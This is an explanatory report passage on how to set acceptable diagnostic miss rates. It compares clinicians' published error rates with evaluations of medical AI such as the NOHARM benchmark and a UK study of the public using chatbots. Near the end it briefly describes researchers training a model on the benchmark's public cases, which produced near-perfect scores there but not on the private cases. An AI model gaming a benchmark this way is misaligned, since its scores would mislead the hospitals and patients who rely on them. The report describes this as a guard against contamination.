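so the threshold is *H* ÷ *B*, the harm of testing divided by the benefit of finding a case. Below it, testing everyone would do more harm than the missed disease, even though some of the people sent home are ill.

Suppose testing causes one serious harm per 1,000 people tested, and finding ten cases prevents one serious harm. The threshold is then 0.001 ÷ 0.1, or 1%. The table below shows what happens if doctors test 10,000 people at three levels of risk.

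| Chance of disease | Cases found | Serious harms averted | Serious harms caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Many of the conference respondents would prefer testing to continue until the risk falls below 0.1%. With these figures, a doctor who did this would seriously harm ten people for each one spared.

Real tests also miss cases and raise false alarms. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives a fuller version of the formula:

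threshold = [(1 − specificity) × *L* + *H*] ÷ [(1 − specificity) × *L* + sensitivity × *B*],

where *L* is the harm of treating a healthy person and *H* now covers only the test itself. If the test in the example catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, and treatment seriously harms 5 in 1,000 of the healthy people who receive it, the threshold rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Fairly ordinary changes in the assumptions are therefore enough to move a limit from one end of ACEP's range to the other.

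Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. False alarms are a large part of the harm. They say 25% to 30% of low-risk patients who go through a chest-pain unit get a false positive or unclear stress test result, after which they are usually admitted and may have an invasive examination of their arteries.

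They then tested software that estimates a patient's risk by finding past patients with the same eight characteristics. (Two of the researchers worked part-time for the company that sells the software.) It put 1,670 of 7,059 new patients below the threshold, and 28 of those 1,670, or 1.7%, turned out to have the syndrome.

The same method gives a similar answer for blood clots in the lungs, the condition that put the Florida pastor in hospital. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* reports that doctors shouldn't order even a simple blood test when the chance of a clot is below 1.8%. The blood test is harmless, but a positive result leads to a CT scan, whose risks outweigh its benefits when a clot is that unlikely.

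The method's weakness is that it requires putting all the harms and benefits on one scale. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, think this is why few clinicians use it, and they suggest running the calculation backwards. If a patient's chance of disease is *p*, treatment makes sense only if failing to treat a sick person is at least (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as bad as treating a healthy one. By this calculation, a surveyed clinician whose limit is 2% treats a missed event as about 49 times as bad as an unnecessary work-up, and one whose limit is 0.01% treats it as 9,999 times as bad. Few people would defend the second ratio if asked directly, unless they were also counting the risk of being sued.

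A risk threshold for one patient also differs from a miss rate for a group, although both are percentages. An adviser can have a good average miss rate and still reassure a group of people it should not have. Suppose doctors send home 900 people with a 0.5% risk and 100 people with a 5.5% risk. On average, ten of the 1,000 will have an event, a miss rate of 1%. But if the threshold is 1%, the 100 people at higher risk should all have had more tests.

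ACEP's range is close to the thresholds that others have calculated, and ACEP Now explains the 2% with the same reasoning about harm and benefit. But the committee's stated basis was an assumption about what patients and providers would accept, and the surveys cast doubt on the part about providers.

### Limits in other kinds of work

In breast cancer screening, the main limits are minimum cancer detection rates for radiologists. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* uses a minimum of 2.4 cancers detected per 1,000 screening mammograms. This is the tenth percentile among American radiologists in a large set of registries, where the median is 4.4. The minimum is based on how radiologists perform, not on a calculation of harms and benefits, so a minimum set this way would rise if all radiologists improved.

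Expert panels have also set minimum criteria by judgment. For examinations that follow an abnormal screening result, one panel of radiologists wanted a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity between 80% and 95%. A ceiling on specificity makes sense because a radiologist who almost never raises a false alarm is probably also dismissing some cancers.

It is hard to tell whether any one radiologist meets such a standard. Diana Miglioretti, who has worked on these criteria, points out in *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured* that American radiologists need to read only 480 mammograms a year. At five cancers per 1,000 examinations, some would see about two cancers a year. A radiologist with the median detection rate would find one cancer or none in more than a third of years by chance, and so fall below the floor. That radiologist would need about 4,200 mammograms, or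 nearly nine years of work at the minimum volume, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was above 2.4 per 1,000.

Such targets often have little evidence behind them. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* examined eleven breast screening guidelines, which together recommended 20 quality measures. The guidelines cited support beyond expert opinion for only five of these measures.

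Colonoscopy has a similar minimum. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In 2024 the main American societies in the field raised the minimum from 25% to 35%. It doesn't directly limit errors. If half of a doctor's patients have adenomas, the doctor can meet the minimum by finding them in 35% of all patients, while missing three in ten of the patients who have them.

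Medical laboratories come closest to having a pass mark. Under American federal rules, an outside program sends each laboratory sets of five samples whose contents the program already knows. For most tests, the laboratory must get at least four right. A blood glucose reading counts as right if it is within 8% or 6 milligrams per deciliter of the true value, whichever is larger. For blood groups, all five must be right, because a transfusion of the wrong type can kill. With only five samples, the 80% pass mark is a crude way of catching a laboratory that has a serious problem, and it doesn't mean that a fifth of patients' results may be wrong.

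Each of these limits covers one task, such as reading a mammogram or typing a blood sample, and one checkable outcome. Each also assumes a standard way of doing the work. Someone eventually discovers at least some of the mistakes, because the patient comes back, a cancer registry records the tumor, or the outside program marks the laboratory's answers.

### Whether the numbers carry over to AI

The derivation of the testing threshold is a good argument for holding AI to the same limits, because neither *H* nor *B* depends on who gives the advice. If a doctor and a computer each pick out a group of patients with a 1% risk, and the next test is equally dangerous for each, both groups have the same reason to go home without it.

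A hospital study of medical history-taking software comes close to this situation. In *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*, patients with acute chest pain answered a computer's questions, and researchers used the answers in calculating four risk scores. Among the patients each score labelled low-risk, the miss rate ranged from 0.70% to 1.5%, and it was below 1% for two of the scores. The researchers judged the software against the limit that clinicians use, which was reasonable because emergency department staff could also take a heart tracing and test the patients' blood. Each score missed only two to six people, so the true rates could be well above 1%.

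Some limits are easier to apply to AI than to people. A radiologist may need nine years to show that she meets the mammography floor, but software that reads for many clinics could read 4,200 mammograms in days. Its developer would still have to wait to learn which women had cancer.

ACEP's 1% to 2% is the risk that remains after an examination, a heart tracing and blood tests, whereas a chat assistant advising the man at home has only his description. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* reports on 280 people who phoned an out-of-hours service about chest pain, of whom 13 (4.6%) had acute coronary syndrome. Neither of two scores based on questions, nor the service's standard protocol, could reliably tell those 13 from the rest. The estimates are rough because there were so few cases, but if questions can't separate the two groups, about 4.6% of the people an adviser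 reassured would have the syndrome, more than twice ACEP's upper limit.

Family doctors, who often have to judge chest pain without a hospital's tests, have no agreed limit of their own for missed cases. Dutch family doctors would like to keep the share they miss between 0.1% and 1.0%, according to *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, which calls on them to reach a consensus, as emergency physicians have tried to do.

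The derivation gives a different threshold for someone at home. After a normal work-up in hospital, the next step may be a stress test or a night on a ward. For the man at home, it is a first heart tracing and blood test, which are much safer. If that step seriously harmed one person in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, and finding a case still averted 0.1 serious harms, the threshold would fall from 1% to 0.1%. An assistant that followed the emergency physicians' figure and reassured people with a 1% risk would then be far too lax. But *H* should also include the harm to other patients if thousands of worried people fill the waiting room, which would raise the threshold again. Pauker and Kassirer's method can be used for AI advice, but whoever uses it has to recalculate the harms and benefits for the setting where people will get the advice.

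Follow-up is harder to replace. Emergency physicians can tolerate a few misses partly because the patient will see another doctor within two weeks. A chat assistant can recommend an appointment but usually can't make sure it happens, and its developer may never learn which of the people it reassured had a heart attack.

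## How often clinicians are wrong

For most conditions, no professional body has published a tolerable miss rate. A hospital committee could instead find out how often clinicians are wrong and require an AI to do no worse. But published error rates for clinicians range from under 2% to over 60%, because some diseases are much harder to recognize than others and because researchers look for errors in different ways and define them differently.

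### How researchers find errors

In most studies, clinicians read patients' records after the event. Dalal, Plombon and colleagues did this for 675 of 9,147 patients on the general medical wards of a Boston hospital (*Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, 2024). Two reviewers read each record, looking for missed opportunities to make the right diagnosis in time. The researchers estimated that 7.2% of all 9,147 patients were harmed by a diagnostic error.

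The researchers deliberately sampled more of the sickest patients, and the rate of harmful errors was 28.5% among those who went to intensive care. Among patients with no warning signs, the reviewers found six harmful errors in 106 records, or 5.7%. That group had about 4,400 patients, so the six errors represent about 250 across the whole group. If the reviewers had judged a few of those records differently, the overall rate would have changed noticeably.

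Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, used the same review form at five Swiss hospitals. They found errors in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%. They included harmless errors, but leaving those out still gives 12%. (The Swiss reviewers counted a patient's inconvenience or dissatisfaction as minor harm, which may explain part of the difference from Boston.)

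*Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) reviewed records of 2,057 consultations at 21 English general practices. It found missed diagnostic opportunities in 4.3% of the consultations, and 37% of these missed opportunities led to moderate or severe harm.

Reading records takes time, so some researchers first search by computer for events that often follow a mistake. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* describes a search at five children's emergency departments. The search flagged 2,937 visits after which the child soon returned and stayed in hospital, needed more intensive care or died. Reviewers dismissed 95% of the visits after a quick look and found 76 errors among the rest, or 2.6% of the flagged visits. This method could find only errors that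 were followed by one of these events.

Reviewers also miss errors that don't show up in the doctor's notes. If a doctor never asks about pain in the arm, the notes may still look reasonable. Researchers can get around this by using standardized patients, who are actors trained to describe a particular illness to a doctor who doesn't know they are acting. In *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, the neurologist David Newman-Toker (2025) cites a study that did this in general medicine clinics and found that only 5% of the costs of inappropriate tests and treatments were evident from the doctors' notes. But actors can't fake an abnormal heart tracing, so the method suits some illnesses better than others.

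Researchers can also check what happened to patients after doctors sent them home. Newman-Toker reports that researchers at two academic hospitals who followed emergency patients over time and telephoned them found harmful diagnostic errors at 18 times the rate they found by reviewing flagged records.

In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier emergency department visits among Americans aged 65 and over who were later hospitalized for one of ten emergencies, such as a heart attack, a stroke or a spinal abscess (an infection that can press on the spinal cord). In 4.5% of 302,837 admissions, an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous nine days. Some of those visits were unrelated to the later emergency. Among similar people on a random date, 1.2% had made such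 a visit in the previous nine days, and subtracting this background rate leaves about 3.2%. Looking back 30 days gives 5.3%. This method doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion, but it leaves out people who died before they could return, and it can't show whether a doctor could have recognized the illness at the earlier visit.

Across general autopsy studies, the median rate of major diagnostic errors was 23.5%, according to *Diagnostic Errors in Obstetric Morbidity and Mortality*. Not all of these errors would have mattered to the patient. In *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings*, a study of intensive care patients, 23.1% of autopsies contradicted the diagnosis in some way, but only 2.3% revealed a missed diagnosis of the most serious class, in which the right treatment might have prolonged the patient's life. Autopsies cover only people who died, and doctors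 may be more likely to request one when a death puzzles them.

Radiology errors can be detected by having a second reader review the same images without knowing the first reader's conclusion. This misses anything both readers overlook, and when they disagree, someone still has to decide who was right. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* quotes an older range of 2% to 5% for diagnostic error in radiology and pathology, compared with up to 15% in other fields. If most images are normal, the overall error rate can be low even when readers miss many abnormal cases.

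Malpractice files are the weakest source for estimating an error rate, because most injured patients never sue and the files don't record how many patients doctors diagnosed correctly.

The table below compares the recent results.

| Setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical wards, Boston | Missed opportunities that caused harm | 7.2% of patients |
| Medical wards, Switzerland | Missed opportunities, harmful or not | 15% of patients |
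| US emergency departments, people 65 and over | Recent discharge before an emergency admission, minus background visits | 3.2% of admissions |
| Five children's emergency departments | Missed opportunities | 2.6% of flagged visits |
| General practices, England | Missed opportunities | 4.3% of consultations |

These rates count different things and use different denominators, so we can't tell from the table whether Swiss wards are less safe than English general practices. Newman-Toker also says that most such studies ignore or badly undercount false alarms. Most of the assistant's errors in the invented chest-pain example were false alarms, so comparing its 20% error rate with any rate in the table would be very unfair to the AI.

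### Disagreement among the reviewers

The experts who judge these errors often disagree. In the Swiss study, two experienced internists initially agreed that 18 patients had suffered an error and disagreed about another 48. After discussion with senior colleagues, the team classified 32 of the 48 as errors. The error rate would have been 5% if the team had counted only the 18 agreed cases, and 19% if it had also counted all 48 disputed ones.

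The reviewers agreed about 86% of the patients. But most patients had no error, so two people who usually answered "no error" would agree about roughly three-quarters of them by chance. Marx and colleagues report a kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, of 0.43, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In Boston, kappa was 0.52 between individual reviewers and 0.87 between the reviewers' joint verdicts and an expert panel's. But two of the panel's members had trained the reviewers, so some of that agreement may come from habits the reviewers learned from them.

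A comparison between AI and doctors would be unfair if researchers counted every wrong diagnosis the AI made but, for doctors, counted only the missed opportunities for diagnosis that reviewers agreed on.

### The national estimate

In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimated how many Americans die or become permanently disabled each year after a missed or delayed diagnosis. Earlier estimates ranged from 40,000 to 4 million. The team started from the number of people who get each dangerous disease, rather than counting errors in hospitals and clinics.

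Their calculation for stroke shows the method. About 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year, and clinical studies suggest that doctors miss or delay 17.5% of the diagnoses, or about 166,000. To estimate how many of these errors do serious harm, the researchers started with five studies covering 1,216 diagnostic errors of many kinds, of which 374, or 30.8%, led to death or permanent disability. They adjusted this share for each disease, using the severity of injuries in malpractice claims. For stroke, they estimated that diagnostic errors seriously harm 9.8% of all stroke patients, or about 94,000 people a year.

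They did the same for 15 vascular diseases, infections and cancers, and applied average error rates to the other diseases in those three groups. The total was 603,000 serious harms. Earlier clinical studies had suggested that the three groups account for 75.8% of all serious harm from diagnostic error, so the researchers divided the total by 0.758 to estimate that 795,000 people a year are seriously harmed, of whom 371,000 die and 424,000 are left permanently disabled.

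To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation many times while varying the inputs within plausible limits, which gave a range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. Counting only each hospital patient's main diagnosis, and not the secondary ones, reduced the total to 549,000. (Newman-Toker is an inventor on a provisional patent for diagnosing stroke with a smartphone, so he has some interest in the subject's importance.)

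### Criticisms and replies

Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, focus their criticism on the 30.8% figure, because every harm estimate depends on it. Two of the five studies behind it asked doctors to recall errors, and doctors probably remember the most harmful ones best. A third relied on voluntary incident reports, which capture only a fraction of events. The other two selected records that already contained signs of trouble. The critics also doubt that missing a secondary diagnosis does as much damage as missing the main one. They prefer the lower total of about half a million and would describe errors as contributing to these harms rather than causing them.

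A study by Lin and colleagues shows why causation is hard to establish. Among patients with spontaneous bleeding in the brain, 31.5% of those whom an emergency department had recently sent home died within 30 days, compared with 37.5% of the others. The difference probably arose because doctors miss the milder cases, which are also less deadly. Being sent home surely didn't improve the patients' chances of survival.

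Emergency physicians objected more angrily to a related federal report from December 2022, also led by Newman-Toker. It estimated that 5.7% of emergency department visits involve a misdiagnosis and that 0.3% end in serious harm from one (Brooks, 2023, *Harsh Criticism for New Report on ED Diagnostic Errors*). In a *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), ACEP and other emergency medicine groups pointed out that the 5.7% was an average of two studies, from Spain and Switzerland, where emergency physicians were trained very differently from those in the United States.

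The Swiss study compared the emergency department's diagnosis with the final one from the ward. Emergency physicians often admit a patient with a provisional label such as "chest pain" once they have ruled out immediate dangers, so a different final diagnosis doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. The letter also traced an estimate of 250,000 deaths a year to a Canadian study in which one patient died, which is far too little evidence for a national death toll.

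According to Brooks, the team that wrote the report conceded that some criticisms were fair and attributed others to misunderstandings. In the national estimate, Newman-Toker and colleagues stress that they took no error rates from malpractice claims and that calculations based on autopsies and on hospital studies gave compatible results.

As another check, Newman-Toker later calculated that diagnostic errors would cause between 164,000 and 656,000 American deaths each year if they accounted for 5% to 20% of the 3.3 million total. This check is not independent, because he took the 5% to 20% from his own team's 2023 paper. He also scaled up the Boston ward study to every hospital admission in the country, which gave about 376,000 serious harms among inpatients alone, 2.8 times his team's earlier figure for hospitals. He acknowledges that patients on those wards may not be typical.

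The total could therefore easily be wrong by several hundred thousand. A hospital committee needs the rates for particular diseases more than the total, and those rates vary even more.

### Why heart attacks are different

The figures below come from Newman-Toker and colleagues. The error rate is the share of people with the disease whose diagnosis doctors missed or delayed. Its plausible range is in brackets.

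| Disease | New US cases a year | Error rate | Seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% (1.0–2.2%) | 0.8% |
| Colorectal cancer | 137,000 | 9.6% (8.4–47.7%) | 5.6% |
| Sepsis | 1,345,000 | 9.9% (2.8–20.6%) | 5.9% |
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% (9.5–27.3%) | 9.8% |
| Blood clots in the veins or lungs | 320,000 | 20.4% (17.0–23.9%) | 10.9% |
| Aortic aneurysm or dissection | 96,000 | 35.6% (21.0–51.7%) | 22.1% |
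| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% (54.6–69.2%) | 36.7% |

The range for colorectal cancer is so wide because studies use different cutoffs for how long a delay must be to count as an error. Rates also vary within a disease. Newman-Toker reports that doctors misdiagnose strokes that cause dizziness about 14 times as often as strokes that cause weakness. In one trial, doctors misdiagnosed more than 90% of patients with a common, harmless inner-ear disorder that causes brief spells of vertigo, an even higher error rate than for spinal abscess.

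A different method gives different rates for the same diseases. Lin and colleagues put the error rate for spinal abscess at 15.6%, about a quarter of the figure in the table. They counted only older people sent home from an emergency department in the previous nine days, so they left out delays in clinics and on wards. Their rate for heart attack is slightly higher than the table's. It was at least 2.1%, which was their lowest rate for any condition and was for bleeding in the brain.

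There is no single clinician error rate for an AI to match, and even the rate for one disease depends on how researchers measured it. Heart attack comes closest to having a settled figure. Newman-Toker argues that the best evidence that an error is preventable is that it becomes rarer when people try to prevent it. His main example is heart attack diagnosis, where he attributes the improvement to new tests, standard protocols for chest pain, and quality measures that carried regulatory and financial consequences.

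Heart attacks are also easier to diagnose for practical reasons. They are nearly 90 times as common as spinal abscesses, so emergency physicians get far more practice with them. A heart tracing and a blood test are quick and cheap, whereas finding an abscess usually takes an MRI scan, which not every emergency department can readily provide. Fear of lawsuits probably adds to doctors' caution about heart attacks. *Burden of Harm from Diagnostic Error Still High* (2023) reports that heart attacks are probably overrepresented in malpractice claims, given how rarely doctors miss them.

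Like ACEP's limit, the 1.5% figure reflects care given with access to a hospital's tests, so it is of little use for judging advice based only on what the man at home typed.

### Differences between individual clinicians

Most of these studies report rates for hospitals or whole populations, so they don't show how much individual clinicians differ. In the mammography registries, the median radiologist's cancer detection rate is nearly twice that of a radiologist at the tenth percentile. A hospital that wants an AI to be as good as a radiologist therefore has to choose which level of radiologist performance to require.

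Some of the variation is due to chance. Suppose that the doctors in a large group are equally skilled, and that each sees 20 strokes a year and has a 17.5% chance of missing each one. In a given year, about one doctor in nine will miss at most one stroke, and about one in eight will miss six or more. If a hospital picked its best performer from one year's results and asked an AI to match that record, it might be choosing the luckiest doctor.

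### What doctors achieve and what they accept

Doctors' measured error rate can be higher than the rate their profession considers acceptable. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in about 11% of people with a dangerous vascular disease, infection or cancer. They note that medical experts generally consider a miss rate below 0.5% to 1% acceptable. But such limits are usually a share of the patients sent home, while the 11% is a share of the patients who are ill. If a tenth of patients have a dangerous disease and doctors miss 11% of those cases, about 1.2% of the people they send home are ill, which is still above the limit but much closer to it than 11%.

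A high error rate can mean that doctors are performing badly, or that nobody could do much better with the tests available. Lin and colleagues see limited room for improvement in conditions that emergency departments miss 2% to 3% of the time, because extra testing also does harm. They want fewer missed cases of meningitis and spinal abscess, but they cite an effort to catch more abscesses that increased testing without improving diagnosis. If a hospital allowed an AI to miss spinal abscesses as often as doctors do, its standard would be a rate that doctors are trying to reduce.

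## How often AI advice is wrong

Published error rates for medical AI vary about as widely as those for doctors, from 3% to more than 50%. On several tests with written cases, the best systems match or beat generalist doctors working without AI, while other systems do far worse on the same cases. Members of the public who consult a chatbot often reach worse answers than the chatbot gives when researchers show it the whole case.

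### What a fair comparison needs

In June 2026, news outlets including KTVU (*Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts*, 2026) reported that chatbots answer health questions correctly about three-quarters of the time. The figure comes from a Penn State University contest in which 34 staff and students submitted 212 health questions, real and imaginary, with the answers they got from one of four chatbots. Nine physicians judged 76.2% of the answers accurate. According to Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*, the chatbots' error rate was roughly double that of human physicians.

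The physicians in the contest judged answers but didn't answer the questions themselves, so the human error rate must come from other studies of other patients. Clinicians' error rates range from under 2% to over 60%, depending on the disease and the method, so the same chatbots could look better or worse than doctors depending on which study is chosen. The contest also offered a prize for the answer most likely to cause harm, which gave some participants a reason to look for bad answers. The average also hides large differences between models. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) reports accuracy of 85% for ChatGPT-4o and 50% for Llama3-8b, a small model that anyone can download. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

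A fair comparison gives the doctor and the AI the same cases and the same information. Otherwise, the gap between their error rates partly reflects the doctor's ability to examine patients. Judges should score both by the same rules without knowing whose advice they are reading, because some people are harsher on machines and others are more forgiving.

The measured error rate can depend more on what counts as an error than on which chatbot is tested. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos et al., 2025) tested Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama3-70B on 222 questions from patients. Fifteen physicians, who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer, marked it "problematic" if it was worse than what a board-certified specialist would write. Depending on the chatbot, 22% to 43% of answers were problematic, but only 5% to 13% were unsafe.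 Only one physician judged each question, so the study couldn't measure how often a second would have disagreed.

Patients' opinions are a poor substitute for expert judgement. In a small study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably.

The measured error rate also depends on how researchers choose the questions. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test in which a fifth of the answers from five popular chatbots were "highly problematic". According to The New Daily (2026), the researchers worded their questions to push the chatbots towards misleading answers, and they used the free versions available in February 2025. Such questions are a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the result probably overstates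 how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer.

### How NOHARM works

Many claims that AI performs as well as a physician rest on narrow or tightly controlled tests, Stanford Medicine (2026) warns. NOHARM, a benchmark built mainly by researchers at Stanford and Harvard, comes closer to ordinary medical work. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, released a first version in December 2025 and a heavily revised one in mid-2026. (Three of the researchers also report consulting or visiting work for Google or Google DeepMind.)

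The cases are electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers chose 100 of 4,356 consultations from Stanford's health system, ten from each of ten specialties. They changed details to protect patients' identities but left in the gaps in context and distracting information that real requests contain. They then made ten variants of each case by altering facts that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks including the originals.

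To score the advice, the researchers needed a list of what a doctor might reasonably or unreasonably do in each case. Eight AI models suggested 17,278 actions, which the researchers reduced to 4,249 by merging duplicates. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action.

The ratings run from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. The ratings in between carry no penalty for harm. The potential harm is severe for omitting a 9 or recommending a 1, moderate for an 8 or a 2, and mild for a 7 or a 3. The researchers treated an error as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe.

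The tested AI system writes free-form advice, which another AI program matches to the list of actions. On a sample of 1,410 judgments, this program agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78).

In one of the scored cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. Her next dose was due in two weeks and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the scoring program found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the infusion more slowly, after drugs to dampen the reaction. That advice sounds careful, and a busy doctor might well have followed it.

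### What NOHARM found

In the 2026 version, Wu and colleagues focus on 20 general-purpose language models and four clinical tools that look up medical articles or guidelines before answering. Depending on the system, they made an error with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser who never recommended anything, and found the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

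Even the worst system was safer than no advice, but it was more than eight times as likely as the best to make a potentially severe error. A single error rate for "AI" on these consultations would be nearly useless to a hospital choosing between products.

The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) attributes the 2.9% to the company's own tool, LiSA, and ranks it first overall. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026) instead reports that a rival, Doximity Ask, ranked first. The chief executive of OpenEvidence, another of the companies, disputed Doximity's score and objected to letting an AI company ask for a retest. A hospital can probably ignore this dispute over the ranking, because Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the four tools in the rate of potentially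 severe errors.

The test can't separate the tools well because its 1,100 tasks aren't independent. They are eleven versions of each of 100 consultations, and a system that fails one version will often fail the others. A rate of 2.9% is about 32 tasks, which could all come from three difficult consultations. With a different 100 consultations, the tools might well have ranked in a different order.

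Doximity has better support for its claim in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) that its tool outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, two general-purpose models from 2026. As a group, the clinical tools did beat the best general-purpose models. But looking things up doesn't always improve a model's answers. When the Penn State researchers gave their older models textbooks and guidelines, a panel of medical professionals and trainees preferred the unaided answers from Gemini and Llama.

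Vendors often quote a different number, the severity-weighted F1 score, on which AMBOSS reports 86% for LiSA. This score combines precision, the share of the AI's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The score weights severe, moderate and mild errors in the ratio 24 to 8 to 1. Suppose a case calls for one action whose omission would be a severe error, two whose omission would be moderate and four whose omission would be mild, for a total weight of 44. Advice that leaves out all four mild actions has a recall of 40 ÷ 44, or 91%. Advice that leaves out only the severe one has a recall of 20 ÷ 44, or 45%, and even with a precision of 90% its F1 score would be only 60%. The weights make the score more sensible than a count of errors, but because of them, a score of 86%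 doesn't mean that 14% of the advice was wrong.

### The older version and the comparison with doctors

People still cite several figures from the December 2025 version, which tested older models. The best model made a potentially severe error in 8.7% of cases and the worst in 22%, while doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 29%. That version also found that 76.6% of harmful errors were omissions, a figure Lazarus repeated in July 2026.

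The best systems' figures of 8.7% and, about seven months later, 2.9% are not directly comparable, because the researchers must have changed the cases or the scoring between versions. The figure for doing nothing rose from 29% to 37% over the same period, and an adviser who never recommends anything can't have got worse. If anything, the new scoring seems stricter, which would mean that the real improvement was larger.

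The earlier version also compared AI with ten physicians, and the best model was 9.7 percentage points safer. The newer version replaces that small group with a randomized study of 101 generalists. Even with AI help, their plans scored below those of many AI systems. Wu and colleagues cite other studies in which language models outscored physicians at diagnosis or treatment planning. Together, these results are good evidence that the best AI systems give better written advice on such cases than a typical generalist working alone.

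In NOHARM, specialists decided which answers were correct, and generalist doctors took the test. Comparing AI with generalists is reasonable for a family doctor whose patient would otherwise wait weeks for a specialist's opinion. It doesn't show that AI is as good as the specialists, so a hospital with a cardiologist on call would need to test that separately.

The error rates probably overstate the danger in one respect. The scoring program often counts an action as omitted if the AI implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without prompting. Wu and colleagues say their results are indicators based on a scoring list, not rates of harm in actual clinics. An error is severe if someone could be severely harmed when a doctor follows the advice and adds nothing.

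In other respects the test may be too easy. The researchers added missing details to some cases to make them clear enough to interpret, and every system got worse when irrelevant facts changed. Most of the consultations are also puzzling but not urgent, so a low error rate on them is weak evidence of how well a system would advise a man who might be having a heart attack.

Newer models will also change the ranking. ARISE Network, the group behind NOHARM, runs the public *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, where developers can submit their systems for automatic testing. The researchers keep 70% of the cases private so that developers can't train models on the answers. A model they deliberately trained on the public cases scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed that pattern.

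### What happens when the public asks

A doctor writing to a specialist knows which facts matter, but someone with a headache may not. Testing an AI only with complete descriptions can't show how well it performs when the description is poor.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to look for help as they normally would, which for most meant searching the internet or relying on what they knew.

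When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than people without a chatbot at choosing what to do, and worse at identifying the condition.

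The transcripts show where the information got lost.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The drop between the first two rows was largely due to participants leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, participants gave only part of the necessary information in their first message. They supplied more later in only seven of those. The man with chest pain would have made the same mistake if he had mentioned moving furniture but not the sweating.

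On average, the models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were right. Participants had no good way to tell which were right, so they often left correct suggestions out of their final answers. Small differences in a user's wording could also change the advice greatly. Two people described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

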